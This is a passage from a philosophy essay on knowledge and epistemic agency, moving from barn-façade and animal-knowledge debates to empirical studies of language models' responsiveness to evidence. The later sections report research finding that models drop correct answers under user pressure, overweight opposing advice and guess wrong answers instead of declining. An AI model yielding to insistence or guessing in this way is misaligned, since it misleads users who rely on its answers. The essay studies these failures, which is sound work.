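The last column gives the probability that the man would be right about a barn-like object picked at random from that region. His reliability is very poor in the county, excellent in the state, very poor in the country and good in the world. The man, his eyesight and the barn in front of him are the same in every row. Brandom concludes that the facts do not determine whether he is reliable, because nothing in nature makes one of these regions the right one. People choose a region when they assess him. One assessor can treat his belief as a sign of a barn and another can refuse to without contradicting the first, because they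 make different assumptions about where he is.

This could suggest that nobody knows anything until an assessor picks a region. Čukljević (2021), in *McDowell and Brandom on Observational Knowledge*, recommends a milder reading of Brandom, on which it is enough that someone *could* attribute reliability to the man. This reading is more plausible, but it does not settle whether he knows, because one possible assessor would judge his reliability within the county and another within the state.

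Zalabardo argues that a different theory can do without the choice of a region. On *truth-tracking* accounts, a belief is knowledge if it is suitably connected with the truth, and he measures the connection with two conditional probabilities. One is the probability that the man believes there is a barn if there is one. Façades do not affect this. The other is the probability that he believes there is a barn if there isn't one, which he could do in front of a façade or in front of open ground:

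Pr(believes | no barn) = Pr(believes | façade) × Pr(façade | no barn) + Pr(believes | open ground) × Pr(open ground | no barn)

If façades always fool the man and open ground never does, this comes to Pr(façade | no barn), the probability that he is facing a façade if he is not facing a barn. To keep this probability from depending on the region, Zalabardo counts every façade in the universe and weights each by the probability that the man is in front of it. He does this because a façade threatens the man's knowledge through the risk that he might have been looking at it, and this risk is small for distant façades. For simplicity, he assumes that the probability of being in front of a façade depends only on its distance.

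Some invented figures show the effect. Suppose that if the man is not facing a barn, there is a 90% chance that he is in the county, an 8% chance that he is elsewhere in the state, a 1.9% chance that he is in another state and a 0.1% chance that he is abroad. Suppose too that façades stand in half of the barnless places in the county and in the other states, and nowhere else. The probability that he believes there is a barn when there isn't is then 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.019 × 0.5, or about 46%. If every façade outside the county disappeared, it would be 45%. If façades filled every barnless place in the other states and abroad, it would be 47%. We can therefore tell that the man is unreliable without surveying anywhere outside the county. If only the façades in the county disappeared, the probability would fall to just under 1%.

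Zalabardo assesses knowledge by the ratio between the probability of believing something when it is true and the probability of believing it when it is false. The man is only about twice as likely to believe that there is a barn when there is one as when there isn't if the county contains façades, but about a hundred times as likely if it doesn't.

The ratio also helps with a problem that the philosopher Sherrilyn Roush raised. A palaeontologist who knows that a certain dinosaur was a vegetarian might instead have become a taxi driver and never thought about it. So even if the dinosaur was a vegetarian, the probability that she would believe it is tiny. But the possibility that she drives a taxi also lowers, by the same factor, the probability that she believes it falsely, so the ratio does not change.

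This is a good reply to the claim that there is no answer because no region is privileged, but it works only if there is a fact about how likely the man was to stand in front of each façade. If he is a tourist who stops at random, the probability is high. If he is a surveyor hired to inspect the one real barn, the probability is close to zero, and both descriptions might fit him. Zalabardo holds that the laws of nature fix these probabilities, even for past events and in a deterministic world. Anyone who doubts this will suspect that the answer now depends on how we choose to describe the man, just as it earlier depended on which region we chose.

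Even if Brandom is right about the barns, he has shown only that someone who calls a creature reliable must have certain surroundings in mind. He has not shown that the creature must give reasons itself, as the participation criterion requires. A biologist, for example, can find out how reliably a bird detects predators on the beach where it nests.

### Ravens, plovers and natural knowledge

Hilary Kornblith wants to study knowledge itself rather than our concept of it. In *Knowledge and its Place in Nature* (2002), he says that philosophers' intuitions about imaginary cases, such as those involving barn façades, should not carry much weight. He points out that chemists did not think they first had to analyse what ordinary people mean by the names of substances. In his view knowledge, like water, is a natural kind, a category that scientists can investigate. The science that investigates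 it is cognitive ethology, the study of animals' minds, particularly in their natural surroundings.

One of his field examples concerns ravens that distract a hawk and steal its egg. Another concerns the piping plover, a small shorebird that nests on open sand. When a predator comes near the nest, the plover may move away from the nest while dragging a wing as if it were broken. The predator follows what looks like easy prey, and the plover flies off once it has led the predator away. Field experiments with human intruders suggest that plovers can also learn which people are dangerous and which are safe to ignore.

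Kornblith argues from behaviour to belief, and then from belief to knowledge. The plover's displays all lead predators away from the nest, but the bird runs in different directions on different occasions, so ethologists cannot say what the displays have in common by listing movements. To explain how the bird manages this, they have to suppose that it represents where the nest and the predator are, and that it wants to keep them apart. A belief, whether true or false, is enough to explain a single display. But explaining why the species has these abilities requires mentioning that they usually get things right, because natural selection would not favour an ability to form false beliefs about where predators are. Kornblith takes knowledge to be true belief produced by such reliable abilities. In the chapter *Knowledge as Natural Phenomenon* (2002), he argues that ethologists who credit animals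 with knowledge are not just using a figure of speech, because their theories use the concept to explain something.

A plover makes no claims and answers no challenges. Kornblith concludes that "Knowledge does not require engagement with the epistemic practice of any community." He judges a practice of exchanging reasons by how reliably it leads people to the truth. If everyone in a village accepted the flight of crows as a reason to expect a good harvest, a villager could answer every challenge to the neighbours' satisfaction and still know nothing about the harvest. Brandom could accept this, since an outsider who does not trust the crows will not count the villager as entitled to the claim. But the outsider would be objecting to the reliability of crows as a guide to harvests.

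Roth, in a review also titled *Knowledge and its Place in Nature*, doubts that the word "knowledge" is as useful as Kornblith claims. Anyone who has watched ravens can predict that they will try to take eggs, and adding that they know something doesn't improve the prediction. Kornblith says that knowledge is needed to explain how a species succeeds in its surroundings, but Roth replies that truth enters this explanation only through Kornblith's definition of reliability. The objection about prediction is stronger against "knowledge" than against "belief". A plover that treats one person as dangerous and another as harmless, because of what each did before, is hard to predict without supposing that it has retained something about them. But one could say everything Kornblith wants to say about the plover by calling its beliefs mostly true and explaining why they are.

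Bermúdez (2006), in *Knowledge, Naturalism, and Cognitive Ethology*, sees a gap earlier in Kornblith's argument. Kornblith says that any sensible account of complex behaviour has to treat the animal as picking up and processing information, and that this already commits one to animal knowledge. But a system can process information without knowing anything, as a thermostat does when it uses information about a room to control the boiler. Ethologists credit animals with beliefs and desires, and these, if anything, distinguish the plover from the thermostat.

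Someone who thinks that only reason-givers have beliefs will say that the plover has an elaborate set of reliable dispositions, some inborn and some learned, and that ethologists use "belief" as shorthand. This position is consistent, but its defenders cannot support it just by pointing out that the plover doesn't give reasons, since everyone agrees on that. They must also claim that a state can have a definite content, such as that a fox is near the nest, only if whoever has it can treat it as a reason for some things and as ruling out others. The plover does something similar in its behaviour, acting one way if it detects a fox and another if it doesn't. The main disagreement about animals is whether that is enough for belief.

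### Two kinds of knowledge

The American philosopher Ernest Sosa distinguishes two kinds of knowledge, which allows both sides to be partly right. In his definition, which Bermúdez quotes, someone has *animal knowledge* of her surroundings, her past or her own experiences if her beliefs about them are direct responses to them, through perception or memory for example, "with little or no benefit of reflection or understanding". She has *reflective knowledge* if she also understands how the fact she knows fits into a wider whole, including her belief in it and how she came to hold it.

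People can have animal knowledge too. A driver who sees that the traffic light has turned red and brakes without thinking seems to have it. If she also considers that her eyesight is good and that the sun isn't shining on the lamp, her knowledge becomes reflective. On this scheme, dogs, plovers and babies can have animal knowledge, and the ability to assess reasons belongs with reflective knowledge.

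Kornblith thinks there is only one kind of knowledge, and that animals provide the standard examples of it. In a later book, *On Reflection*, he adds that reflective knowledge would be better than animal knowledge only if reflection made people's beliefs more reliable, and he denies that it generally does. But reflection could have benefits besides reliability. The pottery expert's tests may not make her much more accurate than judging by eye would, but they give her evidence to show a colleague who doubts her.

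Michael Williams, whose views on these questions are close to those of Sellars and Brandom, takes up the difference between people and animals in *What's So Special About Human Knowledge?* (*Episteme*). On the account of justification that he has long defended, adult human beings are responsible for what they believe. They don't have to reflect on every belief, because Williams, like Brandom, holds that people are entitled to their beliefs by default until there is some reason for doubt. If a woman glances at the station clock and sees, without reflecting, that it is four, then on Sosa's scheme her knowledge looks much like a dog's knowledge that there is food in its bowl. But if a porter tells her that the clock stopped yesterday, she ought to check the time or give up her belief, and anyone may criticise her if she does neither. Nobody can criticise the dog in this way. On a view like this,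 human knowledge is special even when people are not reflecting.

Bermúdez also separates unreflective human knowledge from that of animals, but for a different reason. He says Kornblith relies on a "subtraction assumption", that taking reflection away from human knowledge would leave what ethologists study. Bermúdez objects that even the unreflective knowledge of language users depends on forms of logical reasoning that require language. For example, someone who comes home and sees that the dog's lead is missing may know at once that either her husband or her son has taken the dog out. She hasn't thought about her own beliefs, but what she knows has the form "either... or", and when she hears her son upstairs, she will use it to infer that her husband has the dog.

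How much reasoning animals can do without language is partly an empirical matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition*, kea, large parrots from New Zealand, solve problems by statistical inference that is not limited to one sort of information. This suggests that a bird can use one thing as evidence for another without being able to say so, which is a reason not to generalise from Brandom's parrot to real parrots. It does not show that a kea can think in alternatives such as "either my husband or my son".

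If Bermúdez is right, the plover's knowledge and the driver's may not belong to a single natural kind. The word "knowledge" might then be like "jade", which covers two different minerals. *A Pluralist Account of Knowledge as a Natural Kind* keeps Kornblith's idea that scientists can study knowledge as a natural kind, but allows for more than one scientific notion of it.

### Small children, and what is left of the necessity reading

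Small children are harder to dismiss as knowers than animals are, because everyone who gives reasons was once a small child. A fifteen-month-old who saw her father put a biscuit tin in a cupboard leads her mother there and points. Most parents would say she knows where the biscuits are. On the necessity reading she does not, because she cannot yet make a claim or defend one. Three years later she will know such things and be able to say that she saw him put the tin there.

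When a mother says her toddler knows where the biscuits are, she follows the child to the cupboard because she expects to find them there. Someone who holds the necessity reading could reply that parents speak of a toddler's knowledge as a courtesy, in anticipation of the speaker the child will become, but the mother is relying on the child as she is now. The courtesy also couldn't extend to dogs, which will never become speakers, yet people use "knows" in the same way when a dog leads them to a lost ball.

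Treating participation as a matter of degree helps with children, who acquire different parts of the capacity to give and assess reasons at different times. A two-year-old may protest when someone calls a cow a horse, well before she can say what makes it a cow. There is no more need to find the moment she starts to know things than the moment she starts to speak English. This approach helps little with the plover, which makes no claims and so has none to defend. Counting its learning about intruders as a small amount of revision would stretch the criterion, since the plover revises its behaviour without anyone having given it a reason.

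A defender of the participation criterion can take three positions on animals. The first is to deny that animals know anything. This is consistent, but it rests on a disputed theory of belief and makes much ordinary and scientific talk about animals false or figurative. The second is to allow two kinds of knowledge and claim that participation is necessary only for the kind that people can be asked to defend. The third is to allow degrees of knowledge.

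The second position is the most defensible, with degrees added to it for children. It fits McDowell's suggestion that animals know things in a sense that Sellars's remark about the space of reasons doesn't cover, and it keeps what is plausible in Brandom's contrast between John and the parrot. The position would be trivial if it simply defined the second kind of knowledge as the kind that requires giving reasons. It has content only if the distinction between the two kinds matters for something else, and it seems to. People can rely on a plover's alarm about a fox, but they cannot ask the plover what it saw, tell it that the fox was a dog, or learn from it why it was wrong.

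If plovers know things without taking part in the exchange of reasons, participation cannot ground every attribution of knowledge, and some attributions must rest on reliable belief or something like it. A machine that did not qualify as a reason-giver might then still know things as a plover does, provided it had beliefs. The thermometer would remain excluded, because nobody has found it useful to attribute beliefs to it when explaining what it does.

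## Responsiveness to evidence

Revision is probably the easiest part of normative epistemic agency to test in a machine. A researcher can give a language model a reason to change its answer and see whether it does. The answer has to be right or wrong for the test to work, but it doesn't have to be a claim in Brandom's sense.

*Evidence-responsiveness* is forming, keeping, weakening and dropping claims as the evidence for them changes. Suppose Nadia has read the sign on the library's door, so she tells a visitor that the library closes at eight and advises him to go after dinner. If he shows her a notice that it closes at five this week, she should change both the claim and the advice. If he only asks "Are you sure?", she may want to think again, but he has given her no reason to believe that it closes earlier. If he asks about the opening hours in August, which she has never looked up, she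 should say that she doesn't know.

Other kinds of behaviour can look like responsiveness to evidence. A thermometer's reading changes with the temperature, but a thermometer beside a hot lamp cannot take the lamp into account, whereas John in the tie shop discounts what he sees because he knows about the electric light. A pushover who gives way to every objection will correct her mistakes when the objector happens to be right, but will drop true claims just as readily. A stubborn man who never changes his answer will resist proof as well as bullying. To distinguish Nadia from both of them, a test must check whether people correct their errors and also whether they hold firm.

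### Simion on epistemic agency

Some philosophers doubt that people are agents in forming beliefs, because nobody can decide to believe that today is Tuesday, and a belief seems to be a state, like being tall. Mona Simion replies in *On Exercising Epistemic Agency* that people criticise one another for their beliefs all the time, and that those criticised usually defend the belief instead of calling the criticism misplaced. She also points out that sitting in a chair is a state, but one that is up to the sitter in a way that height isn't. Assertions are plainly up to us, even if beliefs are not.

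On the account she starts from, an epistemic agent is something that can be guided, at least to some small degree, by epistemic reasons such as evidence. This capacity can show in beliefs as well as in actions. A thermometer lacks it, an adult has it, and a three-year-old has less of it than an adult. The agent doesn't have to *give* reasons, so this is a weaker requirement than the participation criterion.

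It is hard to say when a particular belief or statement exercises the capacity. Jennifer Lackey, who writes about false confessions, holds that testimony exercises epistemic agency when it responds to reasons. Her account fits a suspect who confesses falsely after days without sleep, since he isn't responding to evidence and the confession is not really his. But Simion imagines a sexist called George who believes Dan, a notorious liar, over Anna, an expert, because Anna is a woman. George isn't responding to the evidence either, yet his mistake is his own in a way that the confession is not. The account has the same problem with liars, whose statements are their own even though they don't respond to the evidence.

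One could instead consider how the process that produced the statement would behave in other circumstances, as John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza do for moral responsibility. An ordinary liar would notice reasons to speak differently and would sometimes act on them, so his lies count as his own. But much the same is true of the exhausted suspect. And a man so devoted to lying that no reason would ever move him would not count as exercising his agency at all, so a liar could escape responsibility by becoming that devoted.

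Simion's own proposal distinguishes having a capacity from being able to use it. A concert pianist under water cannot play, but she still has the capacity to play. According to Simion, an act is an exercise of epistemic agency if epistemic norms govern it and the agent has an unobstructed capacity to respond to the reasons those norms generate. Nothing obstructs the liar's capacity, so his lies are bad exercises of his agency. Lack of sleep obstructs the suspect's capacity, and bias obstructs George's. Simion accepts that George's belief is therefore not an exercise of his capacity, but she holds him responsible because he acquired the bias through his own fault. This step is the weakest, because someone who absorbed the same bias as a small child would be just as unreasonable but much harder to blame for acquiring it.

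Her distinction is still useful for machines. A model that gives way to a pushy user may have no capacity to respond to evidence, or it may have one that its training obstructs. In the second case, its developers put the obstruction there, so the model resembles the suspect more than it resembles George. We cannot tell from a single failure whether the model has the capacity. But a model that has it must respond to evidence under some conditions. Otherwise we could say that the thermometer has the capacity too and is always obstructed.

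### What a test has to show

A good test therefore checks whether a system revises its answer when given good contrary evidence and keeps it when someone merely insists that it is wrong. It also checks whether the system changes connected claims when it revises an answer, and whether it expresses doubt or declines to answer when it lacks evidence.

The tester also has to judge each revision by the evidence available when the system made it. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) make this point about language models in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, but it also applies to Nadia. If the notice was a prank and the library closes at eight after all, she was still right to change her claim. If she had changed it because the visitor frowned, her new claim would have been true by luck even if the library did close at five.

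### Insistence and evidence

"Sycophancy" is the usual name for a model's excessive readiness to agree with its user. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested for it in four small models alongside the readiness to accept evidence. Each model first answered a question by itself. If the answer was right, the user named a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. If it was wrong, the model received a reference note supporting the right answer. In a further condition, the user presented the same note as a personal opinion. The questions covered common misconceptions, obscure facts, fact-checking and mathematical word problems. These are the averages:

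| Model | Right answers dropped under pressure | Wrong answers corrected after a reference note | Wrong answers corrected after the same note as the user's opinion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

The two Llama models dropped right answers under pressure more often than they corrected wrong ones when given evidence. This comparison may overstate their failure, because the two rates cover different questions, and the ones a model gets wrong are presumably harder. No model corrected more than 17% of its wrong answers when given the notes about common misconceptions, which the researchers built from Wikipedia pages, but some of these notes may not have settled the question. Qwen3-8B comes closest to Nadia.

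The researchers then trained the models to resist pressure. This made Llama-3.1 more stubborn on the fact-checking questions. It gave way less often, by 33 percentage points, but the rate at which it corrected its errors also fell, by about 50 points. Training the models both to resist pressure and to correct their errors helped, but did not always remove the trade-off.

Larger and more recent models show something similar. Shapira and colleagues put multiple-choice questions to two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and to two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. They then added a statement supporting an answer the model had not chosen, attributed either to the user or to a source such as an expert or a textbook. The suggested answer was correct in half of the cases. Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% of the time when it came from the more credible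 sources. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Opus 5 seldom changed its answer in either case, so it wasn't simply better at telling good support from bad. Some of its firmness may have been reasonable, since a model that has correctly worked out an answer has less to learn from a textbook, but it also kept many wrong answers.

A different experiment by Shapira and colleagues bears on why models give way. Models were told that the user would never see their answers and that only an impartial grader would. If they agree with users to please them, they should then agree less, but this made little difference. The researchers conclude that models treat a user's opinion as information and give it too much weight. Approval could still be part of the explanation, since a habit learned from training on people's ratings might persist when there is nobody to please, as politeness does in people.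 But the models also followed a source more often when its stated record was better. When the user and a more reliable source backed different wrong answers, a model that changed its answer usually sided with the source, a distinction the pushover would not make.

Giving way to users and accepting correct suggestions also seem to depend on some of the same weights. In two small models with billions of weights, the researchers set to zero 1,000 that contributed to giving way. The models then gave way less and performed about as well as before on unrelated tasks, but they also accepted fewer correct suggestions from reliable sources.

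### How far an answer should move

Evidence can change a system's confidence in the right direction but by the wrong amount. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) measures the size of this change, mainly in Google's small model Gemma 3 12B. The researchers asked Gemma which of two figures was the latitude of a given city, and calculated its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two options. They then told it what another model had answered and how often that adviser was right, and asked for a final answer. The adviser was fictitious, so the researchers could vary its answers and stated accuracy. In some trials they showed Gemma its first answer, and in others they replaced that answer with "xx".

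Probability theory gives the correct response. If *p* is the model's initial confidence in its answer and *a* is the accuracy of an adviser who chooses the other option, its new confidence should be:

*p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*a*]

With an initial confidence of 80% and an adviser who is right 70% of the time, this comes to 63%. The model should become less sure but keep its answer. It follows from the formula that the model should switch only if its confidence was lower than the adviser's accuracy. The table compares this with what Gemma did when it could not see its first answer:

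| Adviser's stated accuracy | An ideal reasoner switches if its confidence was below | Gemma switched more often than not if its confidence was below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Gemma often changed its answer when an adviser disagreed, even if the adviser was right only half the time, which is no better than chance on a question with two options. On average, opposing advice lowered the model's confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have. In the example above, a drop that large would take the model's confidence from 80% to 37%, and it would switch answers. Agreement raised its confidence only slightly more than it should have.

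Showing Gemma its own answer had the opposite effect. Opposing advice changed Gemma's answer 85% of the time when the answer was hidden and 39% of the time when it was visible. A person who remembers working out an answer carefully might have good reason to stand by it, but Gemma was shown only which option it had chosen. When the researchers said that the visible answer came from another model, Gemma no longer favoured it. Across all kinds of advice, it changed its answer 33% of the time when the answer was visible and 31% when it was hidden. GPT-4o and o1-preview, two older OpenAI models, also favoured their own visible answers.

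Gemma could therefore seem to change its answer too readily or not readily enough, depending on whether its first answer was displayed. In both conditions, however, it changed its answer more often when the adviser's stated accuracy was higher. It responded to the right evidence but gave that evidence far from the right weight.

### Who is speaking

Reliability is a good reason to trust one source over another, but who makes an argument should not affect how well its premises support its conclusion. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) tests whether models judge an argument separately from its source. In a preregistered study, Loi asked several systems to rate the strength of short political arguments from 0 to 1, and varied the organisation named as the source. GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument 0.64 when it was attributed to College Republicans and 0.36 when the same words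 were attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group. It gave a civil-rights argument 0.72 and 0.74 respectively. A simple bias towards one organisation would have raised that organisation's ratings by about the same amount on both arguments. Instead, the model seems to have rated the national-security argument lower because it was an unlikely one for CODEPINK to make, though Loi notes that the study doesn't rule out other explanations, such as how familiar or credible each group seemed. GPT-4o showed only small effects of this kind.

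Loi accepts that an argument's source can matter. When a conservative institute argues for a carbon tax, its willingness to depart from its usual position may be some evidence that the tax is a good idea. But models do not apply this principle consistently. In an earlier and less controlled audit, Claude Sonnet 4 raised its rating of an argument for loosening Germany's debt limit from 0.65 to 0.75 when told it came from Christian Lindner, a politician known for fiscal strictness. In another run, it lowered its rating of an argument for *keeping* the limit from 0.65 to 0.60 when told it came from Saskia Esken, a Social Democrat whose party usually favours more public investment. Both positions were unexpected for the speaker. The model gave a reason each time, and each reason sounds sensible alone, though it may not be what produced the score. Loi objects that nothing in the responses indicates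 when an unexpected speaker should make an argument more convincing and when less.

### Telling belief from knowledge

To assess other people's claims, a participant must be able to attribute a belief to someone without sharing it. *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on 13,000 questions about facts, beliefs and knowledge. If a user says she believes the Great Wall is visible from the Moon and asks whether she believes this, the correct answer is yes, although the belief is false. GPT-4o answered 98.2% of questions about a user's beliefs correctly when the beliefs were true, but 64.4% when they were false. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90% to 14.4%. The models tended to correct the false belief instead of acknowledging that the user held it.

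These errors do not show that the models could not tell a belief from a fact. According to Nature Asia's press release (2025) on the study, the newer models lost only 1.6% in accuracy when the false belief belonged to a third person, as in "Mary believes that...". If they could attribute false beliefs to Mary, they could draw the distinction but failed to apply it to the user. This may be partly because developers train models to correct users' mistakes. In Simion's terms, this looks more like an obstructed capacity than a missing one. Both models are now well over a year old, so the percentages are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

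### Answering without knowing

The firm Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge, AA-Omniscience, in which models can decline to answer. The test deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining, whereas ordinary tests give no points for a blank answer and so reward guessing. The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined.

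The rate measures how often a model that lacks the right answer gives a wrong one instead of declining, so a model can make fewer errors than another and still have a higher rate. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20 has a rate of 50%, while one that gets 90 right, gets 9 wrong and declines one has a rate of 90%. A low rate is no sign of knowledge, because a model can achieve it by declining nearly every question. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's list, at 1%.

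Rates differ widely among capable models. They were 88% for Gemini 3 Pro and 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, two older models. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor, although its accuracy had risen only modestly. How much a model guesses therefore probably depends on how its developers train it.

"Guessing" is also a loose description of what the rate counts, because a wrong answer might reflect the evidence a model had if the texts it learned from repeated the same error. Declining to answer when a fact is missing from memory is only one way of recognising a lack of evidence. Another is to notice, as a doctor must, when a patient's notes leave out something the diagnosis depends on. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani et al., 2026) reports that language models are overconfident when clinical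 information is missing.

### Following a change through

The experiments on pressure and advice scored one answer at a time, so they did not test whether models also changed connected claims. A model's claims can be inconsistent with each other even without pressure, as Llama-3-8B's answers about platypuses were.

Muhammad's *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, a student paper from York University in Toronto, shows how one might test for responsiveness to evidence. In November 2025, Muhammad asked Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. The model opposed a ban and recommended regulation, partly because such companions can comfort isolated people. Muhammad challenged this answer in two ways. In one, Muhammad asked the model to reconsider it in more loaded terms, such as "manipulative targeting". The model took the concerns seriously but kept its conclusion,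 arguing that governments regulate social media and dating apps without banning them. In the other, Muhammad stipulated that long-term studies had found that AI companions make people more withdrawn and harm their mental health. The model agreed that this would contradict the benefits it had cited and make a ban easier to defend, but it never explicitly said that its earlier claim was false. Muhammad concludes that the model described revising its view but did not actually revise it.

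The second challenge is the better test, because it removes a premise and checks what happens to the conclusion. The verdict seems harsh, though. Muhammad had only stipulated the studies, so the model had no evidence that they existed, and a careful person might also say, "if the data showed this, the case for a ban would be stronger." Whether a speaker has to withdraw a claim explicitly is also as much a question about answerability as about evidence. We can learn almost nothing about models in general from one person's interpretation of one conversation. A stronger study would use hundreds of such arguments, present the new findings as real, and include cases where the removed premise is irrelevant and the conclusion should stay the same.

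### How much failure disqualifies

*Epistemic Agency in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026), a paper from the University of Toronto, argues that what models produce is not knowledge because they lack reflective regulation, resistance to revision and normative commitment. It calls reflective control "a distinctly human function". The experiments do not support a general lack of resistance to revision, since Opus 5 often resisted too much, as did Gemma when it could see its first answer. "Poorly regulated" would describe the results better. Counting changed answers does not settle the harder question of whether a model can notice that it is giving way for no reason, and stop.

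One reply is that people fail these tests too. They give way to confident colleagues and rate arguments by who makes them. Kumaran and colleagues compare Gemma's attachment to its own answers with an experiment in which people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. The participants' first decision biased their later estimates of the exact direction. The preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that models are "like people, too sure they are right", and that they are most overconfident on difficult tests.

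Language models' confidence does not fully resemble people's. Xu, Wen and colleagues found in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* that the confidence of three older models varied less with the difficulty of a task than people's does. *AI Chatbots Overestimate Themselves, and Don't Realize It*, a Neuroscience News article, describes a Carnegie Mellon study in which people adjusted their confidence after doing badly, but four chatbots did not. Failing to adjust is more serious than overconfidence because it concerns how the models respond to evidence about themselves. But the study found this failing in particular models, so it is weak support for a claim that only human beings can respond to such evidence.

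If humans can be candidates for knowledge despite these failures, failing at a similar rate cannot disqualify a machine unless something else about the machine makes its failures count for more. According to the independence thesis, its internal constitution cannot do so. A hospital may reasonably demand a higher standard before relying on a model's advice, but this doesn't imply that the model lacks knowledge, since a hospital can also refuse to rely on a medical student without denying that she knows things.

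A better threshold is whether evidence changes a system's answers more than insistence does. A system whose answers changed just as much however well a challenge was supported would only be reacting to being challenged. If its answers never changed, they might be reliable, but it would not be responding to reasons. One small DeepSeek model that Kumaran and colleagues tested came close to this second case, at least on the latitude questions. It answered them about as well as the other models did but failed to follow the adviser. Gemma and the four models that Shapira and colleagues tested meet the threshold, because they changed their answers more often when a challenge had better support. They still fall well short of the standard that Nadia meets in the library.

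The threshold need not be the same for every topic. George responds to evidence from men, and his failure to respond to Anna's does not mean that he knows nothing about the weather. A model could likewise respond to evidence about geography but not about politics. A model that drops a correct answer under pressure may still have known it. A pupil who gives the right date for a battle and takes it back when the teacher raises an eyebrow may well have known the date. But he lacked the ability to stand by it, and people who rely on his answers need to know that.

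## Whether a machine's output is a claim

The experiments on revision did not settle whether a model's answers are claims. Applying the participation criterion depends on this, because someone must make a claim before anyone can defend or withdraw it. Suppose Nadia's library puts a chatbot on its website. A visitor asks about closing time, and the chatbot replies, "The library closes at eight." Nadia made a claim when she told a visitor the same thing, and the question is whether the chatbot did too.

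A chatbot has made a claim only if its sentence has content, meaning that it expresses something that could be true or false, and the chatbot has put that content forward as true. A sentence can have content without anyone asserting it. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne 2024) gives the example of a speaker who says "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" only to test a microphone. The words have their usual meaning, but the speaker hasn't claimed anything about Chad, and it would be odd to ask her how she knows.

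### The argument that the output is meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that a chatbot's sentences have any content. They argue that a language model's output can have a literal meaning only if the model has certain intentions, and that language models cannot plausibly have intentions of the right kind.

To support the premise about meaning, Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe Sita, who sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is, so her listeners think she means a baseball bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said is false. If so, her intention settled what "bat" meant, even though her listeners could not reasonably have interpreted her that way. The speaker must also settle what a word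 like "tall" means. "Malik is quite tall" is true of a five-year-old who measures 130 cm if the speaker means tall for his age, but false if she means tall for a human being. The chatbot's sentence has similar gaps, since it doesn't specify which library it is about or whether eight o'clock is in the morning or evening.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that intentions do more than choose among meanings that words already have. They say that words have meanings only through conventions, which differ between communities. "Boot" can mean part of a car in Britain, but a speaker in Toronto could not expect anyone to take it that way. A speaker therefore needs some intention to follow one set of conventions rather than another. She need not think about this intention, because it can be *implicit*. An implicit intention, on their account, is a connection between what goes on inside her and what she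 says. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and she is talking about the animal if her concept of the animal led her to speak.

Their other premise is about how language models work. Tokens often don't match words or other units of meaning, and the model turns each one into a *vector*, a list of numbers. The letters "bat" get the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. The same type of network can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in its vectors marks them as representing language. The model is trained to predict tokens, so any implicit beliefs it has would be about which tokens tend to follow which. If someone asks Sita the way to New York University, she interprets the question, remembers that the F train stops nearby, and says so because she wants to help. The model does none of this, and because its choice of tokens is partly random,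 it may give an incompatible answer another time.

The point about vectors holds only at the start of the process. Arai and Tsugawa (2024) explain in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* that the network then builds different representations of "bank" depending on whether the text is about rivers or finance. It can presumably separate the two kinds of bat as well. This matters because an implicit intention is supposed to be just an internal state that matches a difference in meaning and explains what the speaker says. Williams and Bayne describe an experiment in which Marks and Tegmark found patterns of activity in two Llama models that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting the activity along these patterns made the models treat false statements as true and vice versa. Such a pattern is closer to a belief about the world than the argument from training suggests,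 though it is not an intention to communicate. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still say that any set of vectors is open to many interpretations. But so is any pattern of activity in Sita's brain, unless something further fixes what it represents, and they have not shown that nothing could do the same for a machine.

### Borrowed meanings

Even if a model has no intentions of its own, its words might get their meanings from the people whose texts it learned from. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen defend this view with the example of Lucy, who has never heard of Peano until she reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which Gödel actually proved. When she repeats the sentence to her teacher, she says something false about Peano, because she got the name from people who use it for him.

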